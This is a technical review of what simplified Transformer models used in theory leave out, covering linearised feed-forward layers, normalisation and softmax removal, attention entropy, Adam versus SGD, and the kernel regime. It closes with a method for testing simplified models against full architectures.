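Bilinear layers, which are SwiGLU layers without the Swish function, remain nonlinear because they multiply two projections of the input:

$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx).$$

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show how to read such a layer directly from its weights. If $w$ and $v$ are the rows of $W$ and $V$ that belong to one hidden unit, the unit computes $(w^\top x)(v^\top x)=x^\top(wv^\top)x$. Only the symmetric part of the matrix $wv^\top$ matters, because the antisymmetric part gives zero when the same $x$ stands on both sides. A weighted sum of these matrices describes any chosen direction of the layer's output. Its eigenvectors $e_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ then split the output into separate squares:

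$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i^\top x)^2.$$

For the two projections in the worked example, the product is $(a-b)(a+b)=a^2-b^2$. Its symmetric matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −1, with the coordinate axes as eigenvectors. A ReLU layer has no such formula because its effective matrix changes from input to input.

Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors per class preserved nearly all the accuracy of small image classifiers. In a language model, they found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next token after "not".

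Bilinear layers lose little performance. In Shazeer's language modelling experiments, they performed better than ReLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues found equal loss for the same training time and marginally higher loss for the same amount of data. Removing only the Swish function from a SwiGLU model is therefore a much milder change than removing the product as well.

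A network of bilinear layers and linear self-attention is still a polynomial in the tokens, so averages can in principle be computed exactly. But each linear self-attention layer triples the degree and each bilinear layer doubles it, so three blocks can reach degree $6^3=216$. Exact calculations are therefore manageable only for very shallow models.

### Fitting linear maps to trained layers

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured how much trained language models use the nonlinearity in their feed-forward layers. For each layer, Balogh used ridge regression to fit a linear map from the layer's inputs to its outputs on 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103. Balogh then replaced the layer with this map and measured the change in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token).

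Fitting the best linear map is different from deleting GELU and multiplying the two old matrices. For a single ReLU unit with a standard normal input $z$, the best linear fit is $0.5z+0.40$, which explains 73% of the variance. Deleting ReLU would give $z$ instead, with twice the slope and no constant. The good results below are therefore evidence about the best linear map, not about a trained network with its activation function removed.

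| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer to replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +118% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513% |

The GPT-2 Medium row leaves out the first layer, which Balogh describes as catastrophic to replace. Pythia is a family of open language models whose attention and feed-forward layers work in parallel on the same stream. Its layers are generally harder to replace than GPT-2's.

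Balogh reports that 70% of GPT-2 Medium's layers "can be fully linearized at under 3% perplexity cost". That result comes from replacing one layer at a time and leaving the other 23 unchanged, so it does not show that perplexity would rise by less than 3% if 17 feed-forward layers were linear at once.

Replacing several layers together raises perplexity far more than the single-layer results would predict. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raises perplexity by at most 2.5%. If these increases compounded, replacing four of these layers would raise it by at most 10%, and replacing twelve by at most 34%. Balogh measured increases of 18% for four layers and 246% for twelve, on slightly different test text. This is probably because each linear map is fitted to inputs from the original network, and replacing earlier layers changes the inputs that later maps receive.

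Further training partly reverses the rise in perplexity. With all twelve layers replaced at once, 300 training steps reduced the rise from 246% to 72%. Balogh also replaced layers one by one from the middle outwards, training the rest for 50 steps after each replacement. Perplexity was below its starting value with up to four linear layers and equal to it with five.

As with the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, the fair comparison is with an ordinary network that had the same extra training. In a longer experiment with this control, the network with four frozen linear layers finished 13.5% below its original perplexity, while the ordinary network finished 14.8% below. Making the four layers linear therefore left perplexity about 1.5% higher than the control's.

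A third version, which kept the nonlinear layers and learned to mix their outputs with those of the linear maps, finished 17.3% below the original. Balogh concludes from this that the nonlinear layers were "actively harmful", but the result supports using both, and the purely linear version did worse than the control.

The small average increase in loss also includes large increases on a few tokens. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, replacing the layer raises the loss on the median token by only 0.003, but on one token in twenty it rises by at least 0.45, so the probability of the correct token falls by at least 36%. Balogh could not predict these cases from the token itself. The correlation between a token's average increase in loss in one set of Wikipedia articles and in another was 0.04.

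Bilinear layers have no activation function, but they are still nonlinear because they multiply two linear functions of the input. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal variables, the best linear approximation to $(a+b)(a-b) = a^2-b^2$ is the constant 0, which explains none of its variance. Balogh cites the good results of bilinear layers as independent evidence that feed-forward layers are nearly linear, but those results show only that a product can replace GELU.

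### Removing the nonlinearity and normalisation together

Jha and Reagen (2024), in *AERO*, trained language models from scratch with different components removed. They wanted fewer nonlinear operations because these are very slow in private inference, where a server runs a model on encrypted text. Their perplexities are low because they trained on Python code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

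The table combines their results for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. The GPT-2 Small results also appear in *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* (Jha and Reagen, 2025). All models kept softmax and processed 128 tokens at a time.

| Normalisation | Feed-forward activation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | GELU | 3.51 | 2.69 |
| LayerNorm | ReLU | 3.59 | 2.76 |
| LayerNorm | None | 4.45 | 3.38 |
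| None | GELU | 4.09 | 3.20 |
| None | ReLU | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| None | None | Not reported | Training failed |

With LayerNorm in place, making every feed-forward layer linear raises perplexity by 27% in Pythia-70M and 26% in GPT-2 Small. Although these models could adapt to linear layers from the first step of training, their perplexity still rose far more than Balogh's figures for single layers would suggest.

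The cost of removing normalisation depends on the activation function. In Pythia-70M it is 16% with GELU but only 4% with ReLU. If the two changes acted independently, the ReLU model without normalisation would have a perplexity of about 4.18, and its actual perplexity is 3.74. In terms of the loss, the interaction is

$$\ln\frac{3.736}{3.590}-\ln\frac{4.086}{3.512}=0.040-0.151=-0.11.$$

ReLU performs slightly worse than GELU when the model has LayerNorm, but clearly better when it doesn't. This interaction is about the same with 256-token prompts. So a theorist who removes normalisation stays closer to a working language model by using ReLU, even if the original model used GELU.

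Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2 without normalisation, using a leaky ReLU with a learnable slope for negative inputs, to see whether training would move the activation closer to linear. A slope of 1 would make the layer linear, and a slope of 0 is ordinary ReLU. The slope ended up near zero across all layers.

The separate effects of removing the activation function and normalisation do not reliably predict the effect of removing both. Based on the separate effects, GPT-2 Small with ReLU would reach a perplexity of 3.60 after both removals, but the activations in the last few layers overflowed early in training. The Pythia-70M ablation did not include this combination, so how the two removals interact in that model is unknown.

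The overflow was a training failure and does not mean that good weights are missing. Jha and Reagen prevented it by learning two scaling factors for each layer:

$$x\;\mapsto\;\beta x+\frac1\alpha\,(Ax+b).$$

This is still an affine map, so the layer can't represent any new functions. With the factors, GPT-2 Small trained to a perplexity of 3.50, slightly better than the 3.60 predicted from the effect of each removal alone. Controlling the size of the feed-forward weights also worked, giving perplexities of 3.62 and 3.64.

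In these models, folding the two feed-forward matrices into one before training gave a perplexity of 3.48, compared with 3.50 for separate matrices. Jha and Reagen could then delete the six deepest feed-forward layers, which raised perplexity only to 3.54. When they deleted a seventh, training failed. Since a linear layer doesn't expand the set of functions these models can represent, the seventh layer must have mattered because of its effect on training.

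More training data did not close the gap to the full architecture. On a collection of books, the stabilised model without normalisation or activation functions had a perplexity 31% above the baseline's with 1.2 billion training tokens and 34% above it with 4.8 billion.

### Attention entropy

Jha and Reagen explain these results by how widely the attention heads spread their weights. For query $i$, the entropy of the attention weights is

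$$E_i=-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\ln\alpha_{ij}.$$

The entropy is 0 when one token gets all the weight and $\ln L$ when all $L$ tokens get equal weight. In the worked example, the weights 0.406, 0.056 and 0.538 have an entropy of 0.86, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. For each head, they averaged the entropy over queries and compared the average with the highest value of any head in the model.

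In GPT-2 Small with LayerNorm, about 90% of heads had attention entropy between a quarter and three quarters of the maximum, with either GELU or ReLU. Without LayerNorm, 58% of heads were in the top quarter with GELU, compared with 23% with ReLU. A head in the top quarter comes close to taking a plain average of the prompt, so it does little to select information. Jha and Reagen call this "entropic overload" and find it mainly in the early layers.

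The model with neither normalisation nor an activation function had problems at both extremes of attention entropy, which was near the maximum in many early-layer heads and close to zero in many deeper ones. Across all layers, 45% of heads were in the top quarter of the entropy range and 33% were in the bottom quarter. Other researchers had already linked very low entropy to unstable training.

Growth in the token vectors could cause the low entropies. For inputs symmetric about zero, ReLU halves the mean square of the hidden units, so removing it without shrinking the weights doubles the mean square of a randomly initialised layer's output. Without normalisation, these longer vectors reach the next layer without being rescaled. If token vectors double in length at each of ten layers, their inner products grow by a factor of about a million, and softmax puts almost all its weight on one token.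 The learned values of $\alpha$ fit this explanation, because they became large in the deeper layers and so shrank those layers' outputs.

On that account, low entropy results from vectors growing too large and is not the original cause of the failure. The remedies that worked all limit the size of the feed-forward output rather than acting on entropy directly.

For the early layers, Jha and Reagen did intervene on entropy, giving each softmax learnable temperatures and penalising heads whose entropy was too far from a learned target. Perplexity fell from 3.48 to 3.21. This supports their view that over-uniform attention hurts the model, although the learned temperatures may account for some of the gain.

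They explain ReLU's advantage over GELU more tentatively, suggesting that ReLU encourages hidden units to specialise in different inputs. The size of the inputs may also matter, because GELU is almost a straight line for small inputs (it turns 0.1 into 0.054 and −0.1 into −0.046), whereas ReLU has the same kink at every scale. Without normalisation, nothing keeps the inputs in the range where GELU bends.

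### Earlier work on simplified blocks

He and Hofmann (2023), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, had already shown that many parts of a Transformer can be removed at once if other parts are changed to compensate. They removed the residual connections, the value and output matrices and, in one version, normalisation. Their attention layer initially passes each token through unchanged, which partly replaces the residual connection. The simplified blocks that kept normalisation trained as fast as ordinary pre-norm blocks and used about 15% fewer parameters.

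He and Hofmann kept the nonlinear feed-forward layers. When they removed the residual connection around these layers, they made the activation functions more linear, based on theory about signals at the start of training. Training was still much slower, so they ran attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel and kept a standard activation function. Without normalisation, this design trained slightly more slowly per step and produced invalid numbers on a few sequences during fine-tuning.

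Jha and Reagen later combined this simplified attention with linear feed-forward layers. GPT-2 Small then reached a perplexity of 3.97, compared with 3.48 when it had linear feed-forward layers and ordinary attention. When they increased the depth from 12 layers to 18, the combination failed to train. Removing the value and output matrices barely affects performance when the feed-forward layers are nonlinear, but apparently hurts it when they are linear. A theorist who cites He and Hofmann to justify simplified attention should therefore check that the rest of the model resembles theirs.

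### Removing softmax as well

The largest reported loss from combined removals is in a puzzle-solving model. In *Universal Reasoning Model*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small Transformer that applies the same four layers repeatedly. They tested it on ARC-AGI 1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. The table shows how often the model's first answer was correct.

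| Change | Correct on first attempt |
|---|---|
| Full model | 53.75% |
| Remove the short convolution | 45.25% |
| Replace SwiGLU with SiLU | 29.75% |
| Replace SiLU with ReLU | 28.63% |
| Remove softmax from attention | 2.00% |

The rows are cumulative. Gao and colleagues write that they removed the components "progressively", and replacing SiLU with ReLU makes sense only after SiLU has replaced SwiGLU. The final 2% therefore comes from a model that already lacked its convolution and gated feed-forward layers. The experiment does not show what the full model would score if only softmax were removed.

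The last model is not linear either, since it still has ReLU, RMSNorm and products of queries and keys. Gao and colleagues kept normalisation because removing it typically made training fail. They used the same settings throughout, and different ones might have helped the weaker models. With 1,000 attempts per puzzle, the version without softmax still solved 15% of the puzzles, so it kept some useful ability.

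Replacing SwiGLU with SiLU in the feed-forward layer removes the product of two projections and lowers the score by 15.5 points. Then exchanging one activation curve for another lowers it by only 1.1 points. This suggests that the product matters more than the exact shape of the curve, which would favour a bilinear layer over a linear one as a simplification. But Gao and colleagues did not test a bilinear layer, and SwiGLU also has an extra matrix, which may account for part of the larger drop.

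They conclude that the feed-forward layer, rather than attention, is the model's main source of nonlinearity, partly because the short convolution helped most when placed inside it. The last row of the table seems to conflict with this, since removing softmax did the most damage. The order of removal could explain the difference, because the model may depend more on softmax once the feed-forward layers are weaker.

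### Stored facts

Attention-only theory describes how information moves between tokens, but explains little about how a network then processes the contents of each token. On a one-token prompt, softmax gives the token a weight of 1, so an attention-only network without normalisation applies a fixed linear map to it.

Recalling a fact can require more than a linear map. Suppose attention has added a vector for a country to a vector for a question, which is either "Is it an island country?" or "Is it landlocked?" The correct answers are yes and no for Japan, and no and yes for Switzerland. With a linear map, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is the sum of a number for the country and a number for the question. The two "yes" answers require the sum of all four numbers to be positive, and the two "no" answers require the same sum to be negative, so no linear map can get all four answers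 right.

If $s$ and $r$ are 1 or −1 and stand for the country and the question, two ReLU units are enough:

$$\text{ReLU}(s+r)+\text{ReLU}(-s-r)-1.$$

This is 1 when $s$ and $r$ agree and −1 when they differ. A single bilinear unit can do the same by computing $sr$.

Attention can also combine a country and a question while they are still in separate tokens, because its scores multiply queries by keys. The example therefore doesn't prove that attention-only networks cannot store facts. But Jha and Reagen cite several studies that link factual recall in ordinary language models to the early feed-forward layers. Their experiments measured only perplexity, not how much factual knowledge the models with linear layers lost. A theorem about a model that omits or linearises these layers cannot establish how many facts a feed-forward layer of a given width can hold, or how editing its weights to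 change one fact affects the others.

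## Whether linearised models train like real Transformers

Papers that use linear self-attention to study training usually cite the optimisation study by Ahn and colleagues, who found that a tiny linear model reproduces five features reported for full Transformers. Their results show that the Adam optimiser's advantage requires neither softmax nor text, but are much weaker evidence that the advantage has the same cause in both models.

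### The five features

The model has three layers of linear self-attention, with merged query and key matrices and no feed-forward layers or normalisation. It learns in-context linear regression with five-dimensional inputs, so it has only 216 weights. The basic setting has 20 examples per prompt, with standard normal inputs. The second has 5 examples per prompt. The third has 20, but its inputs are heavy-tailed, so most of the input vectors are very short and a few are very long. Their squared length has a mean of 1 and a median of about 0.006.

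Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a random batch and uses one learning rate for all weights, whereas Adam, like AdamW, scales each weight's step separately. Ahn and colleagues used momentum and gradient clipping with both SGD and Adam, and chose the best of ten learning rates for each.

| Feature | What it measures | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's advantage | Training loss over time | Lower with Adam in all three settings |
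| Heavy-tailed gradient noise | How often a batch's gradient is far from the average gradient | More often than for a Gaussian |
| Robust condition number | Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian divided by the median one | Higher with SGD |
| Directional smoothness | Curvature of the loss along the step just taken | Lower with Adam |
| Gradient-dependent smoothness | Whether curvature grows with the gradient | Yes, to some extent |

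The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a step $\Delta$, directional smoothness is $\Delta^\top H\Delta/\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, and a lower value means less curvature along the step. A high condition number of $H$ slows gradient descent because the direction with the most curvature limits the learning rate, which is then too small for the flatter directions.

The next table gives SGD's robust condition number divided by Adam's, at two points in training.

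| Model | Step 750 | Step 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Transformer, layer 15 | 1.65 | 2.01 |
| Full Transformer, layer 17 | 1.91 | 1.43 |
| Full Transformer, layer 22 | 3.54 | 2.28 |
| Linear, 20 examples | 1.76 | 1.58 |
| Linear, 5 examples | 3.14 | 5.98 |
| Linear, heavy-tailed inputs | 9.57 | 6.53 |

All the ratios are above 1, and those for the basic linear setting are close to those for the full Transformer. The 9.57 is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 13.3. The full-Transformer figures come from a 2022 paper by Jiang, Malik and Li, who approximated the eigenvalues by the diagonal entries of the Hessian, which can change the ratio a lot. For example, a 3×3 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0.9 everywhere else has a ratio of 1 when computed from its diagonal entries and 28 when computed from its eigenvalues. The table is therefore evidence that the ratios for the two models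 agree in direction, but not that they are similar in size.

### Heavier tails and more layers

Ahn and colleagues tested the effect of heavy tails by comparing the heavy-tailed inputs with inputs of length 1, which have the same average squared length. Heavy tails in the inputs produced heavier tails in the gradient noise and a larger gap in condition number. Both optimisers became slower, but Adam's relative advantage hardly changed. If heavy-tailed noise were the main reason for that advantage, it should have grown. This experiment is a better use of the small model than the comparison of features, because it changes a supposed cause and observes the effect.

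Depth had a clearer effect. As the number of layers rose from two to eight, both optimisers reached a lower loss, and the gap between them widened. The gradient noise had heavier tails with six or eight layers than with two or four, and the difference in condition number was larger with four or more layers than with two. These effects are therefore unlikely to appear at full strength in a one-layer model, which is the easiest to analyse.

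Ahn and colleagues also found the gap when the labels depended nonlinearly on the inputs. They passed the inputs through a random ReLU network before computing the labels, and added a ReLU layer before the attention layers.

### Signs of a good run

Some of the five features may accompany successful training without causing it. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 1.3 billion tokens with different batch sizes. SGD matched Adam with 64 sequences per batch but did much worse with 1,024. In longer runs with batches of 8 and 16 sequences, SGD did better than Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

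They also measured the curvature along each step. It was higher for SGD than for Adam with large batches, but similar for the two with small batches, where SGD did well. The measure thus depends on how well training is going, whichever optimiser is used. Lower curvature for Adam in the linear model therefore adds little to the finding that Adam trains it faster. The condition number may have the same weakness, since it also depends on the path each optimiser takes.

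### Rare words

One explanation of Adam's advantage depends on rare words, which the regression task does not contain. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) argue in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that SGD learns these words too slowly. If the $k$th most common of 10,000 words has a frequency proportional to $1/k$, the 1,000th makes up only 0.01% of the text. But the words rarer than that together make up 24%, so slow progress on them raises the average loss.

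They illustrate the mechanism with one weight per word. Each weight $w_k$ has the loss $w_k^2/2$, multiplied by the word's frequency $\pi_k$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

$$w_k(t)=(1-\eta\pi_k)^t\,w_k(0).$$

Suppose $\eta$ is just large enough to fit the most common word in one step. After 100 steps, the weight for the tenth most common word has shrunk to 0.003% of its starting value, but the weight for the 1,000th is still at 90%. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, moves every weight by the same amount at each step, so a word's frequency does not affect how fast its weight changes.

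Kunstner and colleagues created the same problem in image classification. They added about 10,000 rare classes, with five examples each, to the ten digits of MNIST, so that rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. The effect also appeared with full-batch training, so random sampling of rare classes isn't the cause.

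In-context linear regression has no words or classes, so class imbalance cannot explain Adam's advantage in the linear model. Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that result and do not present class imbalance as the only cause. They suggest that some internal features may be rarer than others, which could create a similar imbalance.

### Batch size, data and architecture

Class imbalance doesn't fully explain the gap in language models either. The words were just as unevenly distributed in Srećković and colleagues' small-batch runs, where SGD matched Adam. They offer an explanation based on gradient noise. If one weight has true gradient $g$ and its noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ for a single example, the average sign over batches of size $B$ is

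$$\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac B2}\,\frac g\sigma\Big).$$

For $g/\sigma=0.01$, this is 0.06 at $B=64$ and 0.25 at $B=1{,}024$. Sign descent therefore moves about four times as far per step in the right direction, while SGD's average step stays the same. With a fixed amount of data, the larger batch allows a sixteenth as many steps. With the same learning rate, sign descent therefore covers about a quarter of the distance it covers at $B=64$, and SGD covers a sixteenth.

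Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tested several explanations for Adam's advantage over SGD across language, images, genomes and molecules. Adam still did better when they replaced softmax attention with convolutions. It also did better on DNA, whose five symbols are nearly equally common, and on a molecular regression task, where SGD's final error was about 20% higher. These results support Ahn and colleagues' finding that Adam can outperform SGD without softmax or classes.

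Other results show that Adam's advantage over SGD depends on the setting. In a vision Transformer trained on a large image collection, SGD reached a loss about 12% lower than Adam's. On an image set with deliberately imbalanced classes, updating the architecture and clipping gradients shrank Adam's advantage by about 93%. In most of the settings tested, SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones, and the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on both the data and the architecture. Ahn and colleagues varied the inputs and the depth but not the batch size, so their study does not show whether the linear model has such a crossover, or where it would be.

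Zhang and colleagues also trained parts of a 50-million-parameter language model with Adam and the rest with SGD.

| Parts trained with Adam | Training loss | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.995 | 0% |
| Normalisation | 3.962 | 11% |
| Embedding | 3.891 | 33% |
| Output layer | 3.780 | 69% |
| All three | 3.719 | 88% |
| Whole model | 3.683 | 100% |

The linear model has none of these three parts, so most of Adam's advantage in this language model disappears when Adam trains only the parts it leaves out. Adam may still help the attention layers, since the separate shares overlap (they add up to 113%) and the table has no run with Adam on attention alone. But an explanation that works in the linear model may account for only a small part of the gap in a language model.

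### What softmax does to the loss

Removing softmax also changes the shape of the loss. Suppose a query chooses between two tokens with values 0 and 1, and the correct output is 1. If softmax gives the wrong token a weight of $p$, the squared error is $p^2$. Its slope and curvature, as the right token's score rises, are

$$-2p^2(1-p)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2p^2(1-p)(2-3p).$$

With softmax attention, the error has negative curvature when the wrong token's weight $p$ is more than two thirds. At $p=0.999$ the error is almost as large as it can be, but the slope is only −0.002, so gradient descent barely moves. With linear self-attention, the output equals the right token's score $s$, and the error is $(1-s)^2$. This error has a curvature of 2 everywhere, and its slope is steepest where the error is largest.

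In *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024) derived the full Hessian of the squared-error loss for one self-attention layer. The block for the query weights contains second derivatives of softmax, which can make the curvature negative. These terms vanish in a linear attention layer, whose output is linear in the query matrix when the other matrices are fixed. The loss of a single linear attention layer is therefore convex in each matrix separately, though not in all of them together.

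Ormaniec and colleagues also found that softmax makes the Hessian more uneven across groups of weights. In a one-block GPT-2 at the start of training, the Hessian entries for query weights were much smaller than those for value weights. Some researchers attribute Adam's advantage to this unevenness. A model without softmax is a poor test of their explanation because it lacks one source of the unevenness.

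*Unraveling the Gradient Descent Dynamics of Transformers* (2024) plots the loss around trained models and reports that it looked more complicated with softmax attention than with Gaussian-kernel attention. This is only indirect evidence about linear self-attention, because such plots show just a slice of a high-dimensional parameter space and Gaussian-kernel attention is itself nonlinear.

### The kernel regime

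Theorists sometimes simplify training further by assuming that the network is very wide. Each weight then has to move only slightly to fit the data, and the output is almost linear in the change of the weights $\theta$:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Training then amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, known as the neural tangent kernel. To compare two inputs, it takes the gradient of the output with respect to the starting weights at each input and multiplies the two gradients as an inner product. Theorists call this the kernel regime. Because the kernel stays fixed, results from this regime cannot describe how a network learns new features. (Bai and Huang's solvable model needs no such assumption, since its predictions are exactly linear in the trained weights at any width.)

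*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) studies an unusual form of attention with no trained weights. The attention layer treats every training image as a token, replaces the matrix of images $X$ with $XX^\top X$, and passes the rescaled rows to a two-layer ReLU network. Before rescaling, attention changes the matrix of inner products between images from $G=XX^\top$ to $G^3$, which cubes the ratio $\kappa$ of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest positive one.

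For $n$ images, the analysis gives a required width of order $\kappa^6n\log n$, which exceeds $10^{24}$ hidden units for MNIST and $10^{29}$ for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. But the proof only gives an upper limit on how far a network of a given width can be from the kernel regime. It shows that such widths are sufficient but not that they are necessary, so "cannot" in the title is too strong.

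They also measured the distance between trained networks and the predictions of the infinite-width kernel.

| Network | 16 units | 1,024 units | 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU only | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST, with linearised attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU only | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with linearised attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

With attention, the network's distance from its limit grows across these widths. On CIFAR-10, though, the attention network is closer to its limit than the ReLU network is to its own at every width shown. The experiments are a good reason not to assume that linearised attention trains in the kernel regime, but they don't rule it out.

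Softmax attention appeared to be in the kernel regime at every width only because its kernel had collapsed to rank one. The images have length 1, and MNIST images have 784 coordinates, so dividing the attention scores by $\sqrt{784}=28$ leaves them between −0.036 and 0.036. The largest attention weight is then at most about 7% greater than the smallest, and every output is close to the average image. A kernel that does not distinguish between inputs matches its infinite-width limit trivially and is useless for prediction.

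Linearised attention avoids this collapse because it drops the average that dominates softmax attention at small scores. A softmax layer with trained queries and keys could also avoid the collapse by learning larger scores. Anyone reporting that a softmax model is close to its kernel limit should therefore check that the kernel still distinguishes inputs.

### Questions for the linear model

The linear model is well suited to testing whether something is necessary for an effect, because one counterexample, even in a small model, shows that it isn't. Adam outperforms SGD in this model, which has no softmax, feed-forward layers or vocabulary, so none of these is necessary for Adam's advantage.

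A linear Transformer can also show how an optimiser copes with badly conditioned data. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* that a version of Muon without momentum trains a one-layer linear Transformer in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the condition number $\kappa$ of the task's covariance matrix. Muon orthogonalises the gradient, so the weights move as fast in directions where the gradient is small as in those where it is large. Their lower bounds on the number of steps grow as $\sqrt\kappa$ for gradient descent and as $\kappa$ for sign descent.

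Ma and colleagues describe this as an advantage over Adam, but the theorem is about sign descent without momentum. The bounds also give no reason to expect sign descent to beat gradient descent, so they don't explain the gap that Ahn and colleagues observed in a similar model.

One possible cause is easy to test there. Adam rescales individual weights, so it should help most when the steep and flat directions of the loss line up with individual weights. Rotating the inputs would change that alignment without making the task harder or easier. If rotation leaves the distribution of starting weights unchanged, SGD would perform the same on average, so any change in the gap between the two would come from Adam.

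The linear model cannot predict how large Adam's advantage will be in a language model, which layers need Adam, or at what batch size SGD falls behind. It also cannot explain the problems that arise when softmax puts nearly all its weight on the wrong token, or the instability that normalisation prevents in deep networks. To study rare words, a theorist would have to add something like them to the task, for instance by making the $k$th input coordinate nonzero in only a fraction $1/k$ of prompts. If Adam's advantage then grew, that would support Kunstner and colleagues' suggestion that rare features can have the same effect as rare words.

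## Checking a simplified model against the full architecture

When no proof extends a result from the simplified model to the full architecture, the remaining option is to train both and compare them. Moving from one to the other in small steps helps, because any disagreement between successive models then has few possible causes.

### Writing down the prediction

The theory should predict a number, and the experimenter should decide before training how large a gap between the predicted and measured values would count against the theory. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) ask theorists to make quantitative predictions that simple, repeatable measurements can test, and to state clearly where each theory stops applying.

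Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, make a prediction of this kind. They study in-context linear regression when neighbouring inputs in the prompt resemble each other. According to their theory of linear attention, $L$ correlated examples are worth only

$$L_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,L$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the label noise, and the noiseless labels have variance 1. To get $k_2$, add up the squared correlations of one example with every example in the prompt, including itself, and average over examples. It equals 1 when the examples are independent.

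In the experiments, the correlation between two examples $r$ places apart is $e^{-r/\xi}$. With $\xi=2$, $\rho=0.01$ and 128 examples, $k_2$ is 2.15, so the prompt should be worth about 60 independent examples. An experimenter could decide in advance that the rule fails if the measured error corresponds to fewer than 54 or more than 66 independent examples. This margin has to exceed the noise between runs. With five seeds, as in the experiments, a 95% confidence interval for the average is the average plus or minus 1.2 standard deviations.

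### Testing the theory in its own model

The next step is to test the prediction on the simplified model at finite size. Many formulas are exact only as the dimension and the number of prompts go to infinity, and some derivations use unproved approximations. If the simplified model disagrees with the prediction, the likely cause is one of these limits or approximations rather than the removal of normalisation, softmax or ReLU.

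The effective-length rule, for example, requires correlations that stay short as the prompt grows. If $\xi$ is always half the prompt length, the formula gives fewer than three independent examples at any length. Averages over the prompt then do not converge as it grows, and in simulations by Letey and colleagues the theory failed when correlations were this strong.

After that, the experimenter should train the parameters that the theory had merged or set to zero, while keeping attention linear. Going straight from the theory to softmax would mix the effects of softmax and the newly trained weights. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) tests its theory in this order, first on a fully trained linear attention layer and then on a layer that applies softmax to the same kind of scores.

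### Restoring the components

The next step is to restore softmax, normalisation and the feed-forward nonlinearity one at a time, then in pairs, then all together. Including the relaxed model, this makes eight models, or 40 runs with five seeds each. The pairs matter because the effect of removing one component depends on which others are missing, as it did in Jha and Reagen's GPT-2 experiments.

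If testing all eight combinations of normalisation, softmax and ReLU is too much work, researchers can choose which component to restore first based on the claim they are testing. *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* (2025) is about learning nonlinear rules, so it adds a nonlinear feed-forward network to a single linear attention layer. If the model had also used softmax, either component could have captured the nonlinearity.

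When a component is restored to check a simplified model, everything else should stay the same. In the comparison by Letey and colleagues, the softmax models have an input embedding with a separate channel for labels, while the linear models work directly on the raw tokens and start from different weights. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from these choices rather than from softmax.

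### Changing the data

A theory's predictions may match a full Transformer's behaviour only because the data satisfy the theory's assumptions. Experimenters should therefore test the match on data that violate those assumptions, preferably one at a time.

Letey and colleagues compared linear and softmax attention in two stages. When the examples were correlated but the query was independent of them, the effective-length rule held approximately for both. When they then made the query resemble the examples just before it, the error fell in every model, modestly with linear attention and much more with softmax.

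A likely reason is that softmax can favour the most similar examples. With $\xi=2$, the query's inner product with the last example averages 0.61, while with unrelated examples it is typically about 0.18 in 32 dimensions. A test with only independent examples would have missed this difference between the architectures.

A check can also drop the assumption that the rule is linear. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear attention learns only the linear part of a rule $y=f(w^\top x)$ and that the rest acts as noise. Suppose $t=w^\top x$ is standard normal and $y=t^3$. The best linear fit is $3t$, which explains 9 of the 15 units of variance in $y$. The remaining 6 act as noise, even though $x$ and $w$ determine $y$ exactly. A full Transformer with nonlinear feed-forward layers may therefore do better than the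 theory predicts.

### Comparing mechanisms

Two models can solve a task equally well in different ways. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) trained a one-layer model on a task that depends on a trigger token, then replaced softmax with ReLU attention and kept everything else the same. The two models had comparable accuracy, but at every position without a trigger, the softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first token, while the ReLU model put almost none there. Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing to retrieve still has to attend somewhere, whereas ReLU weights can all be zero.

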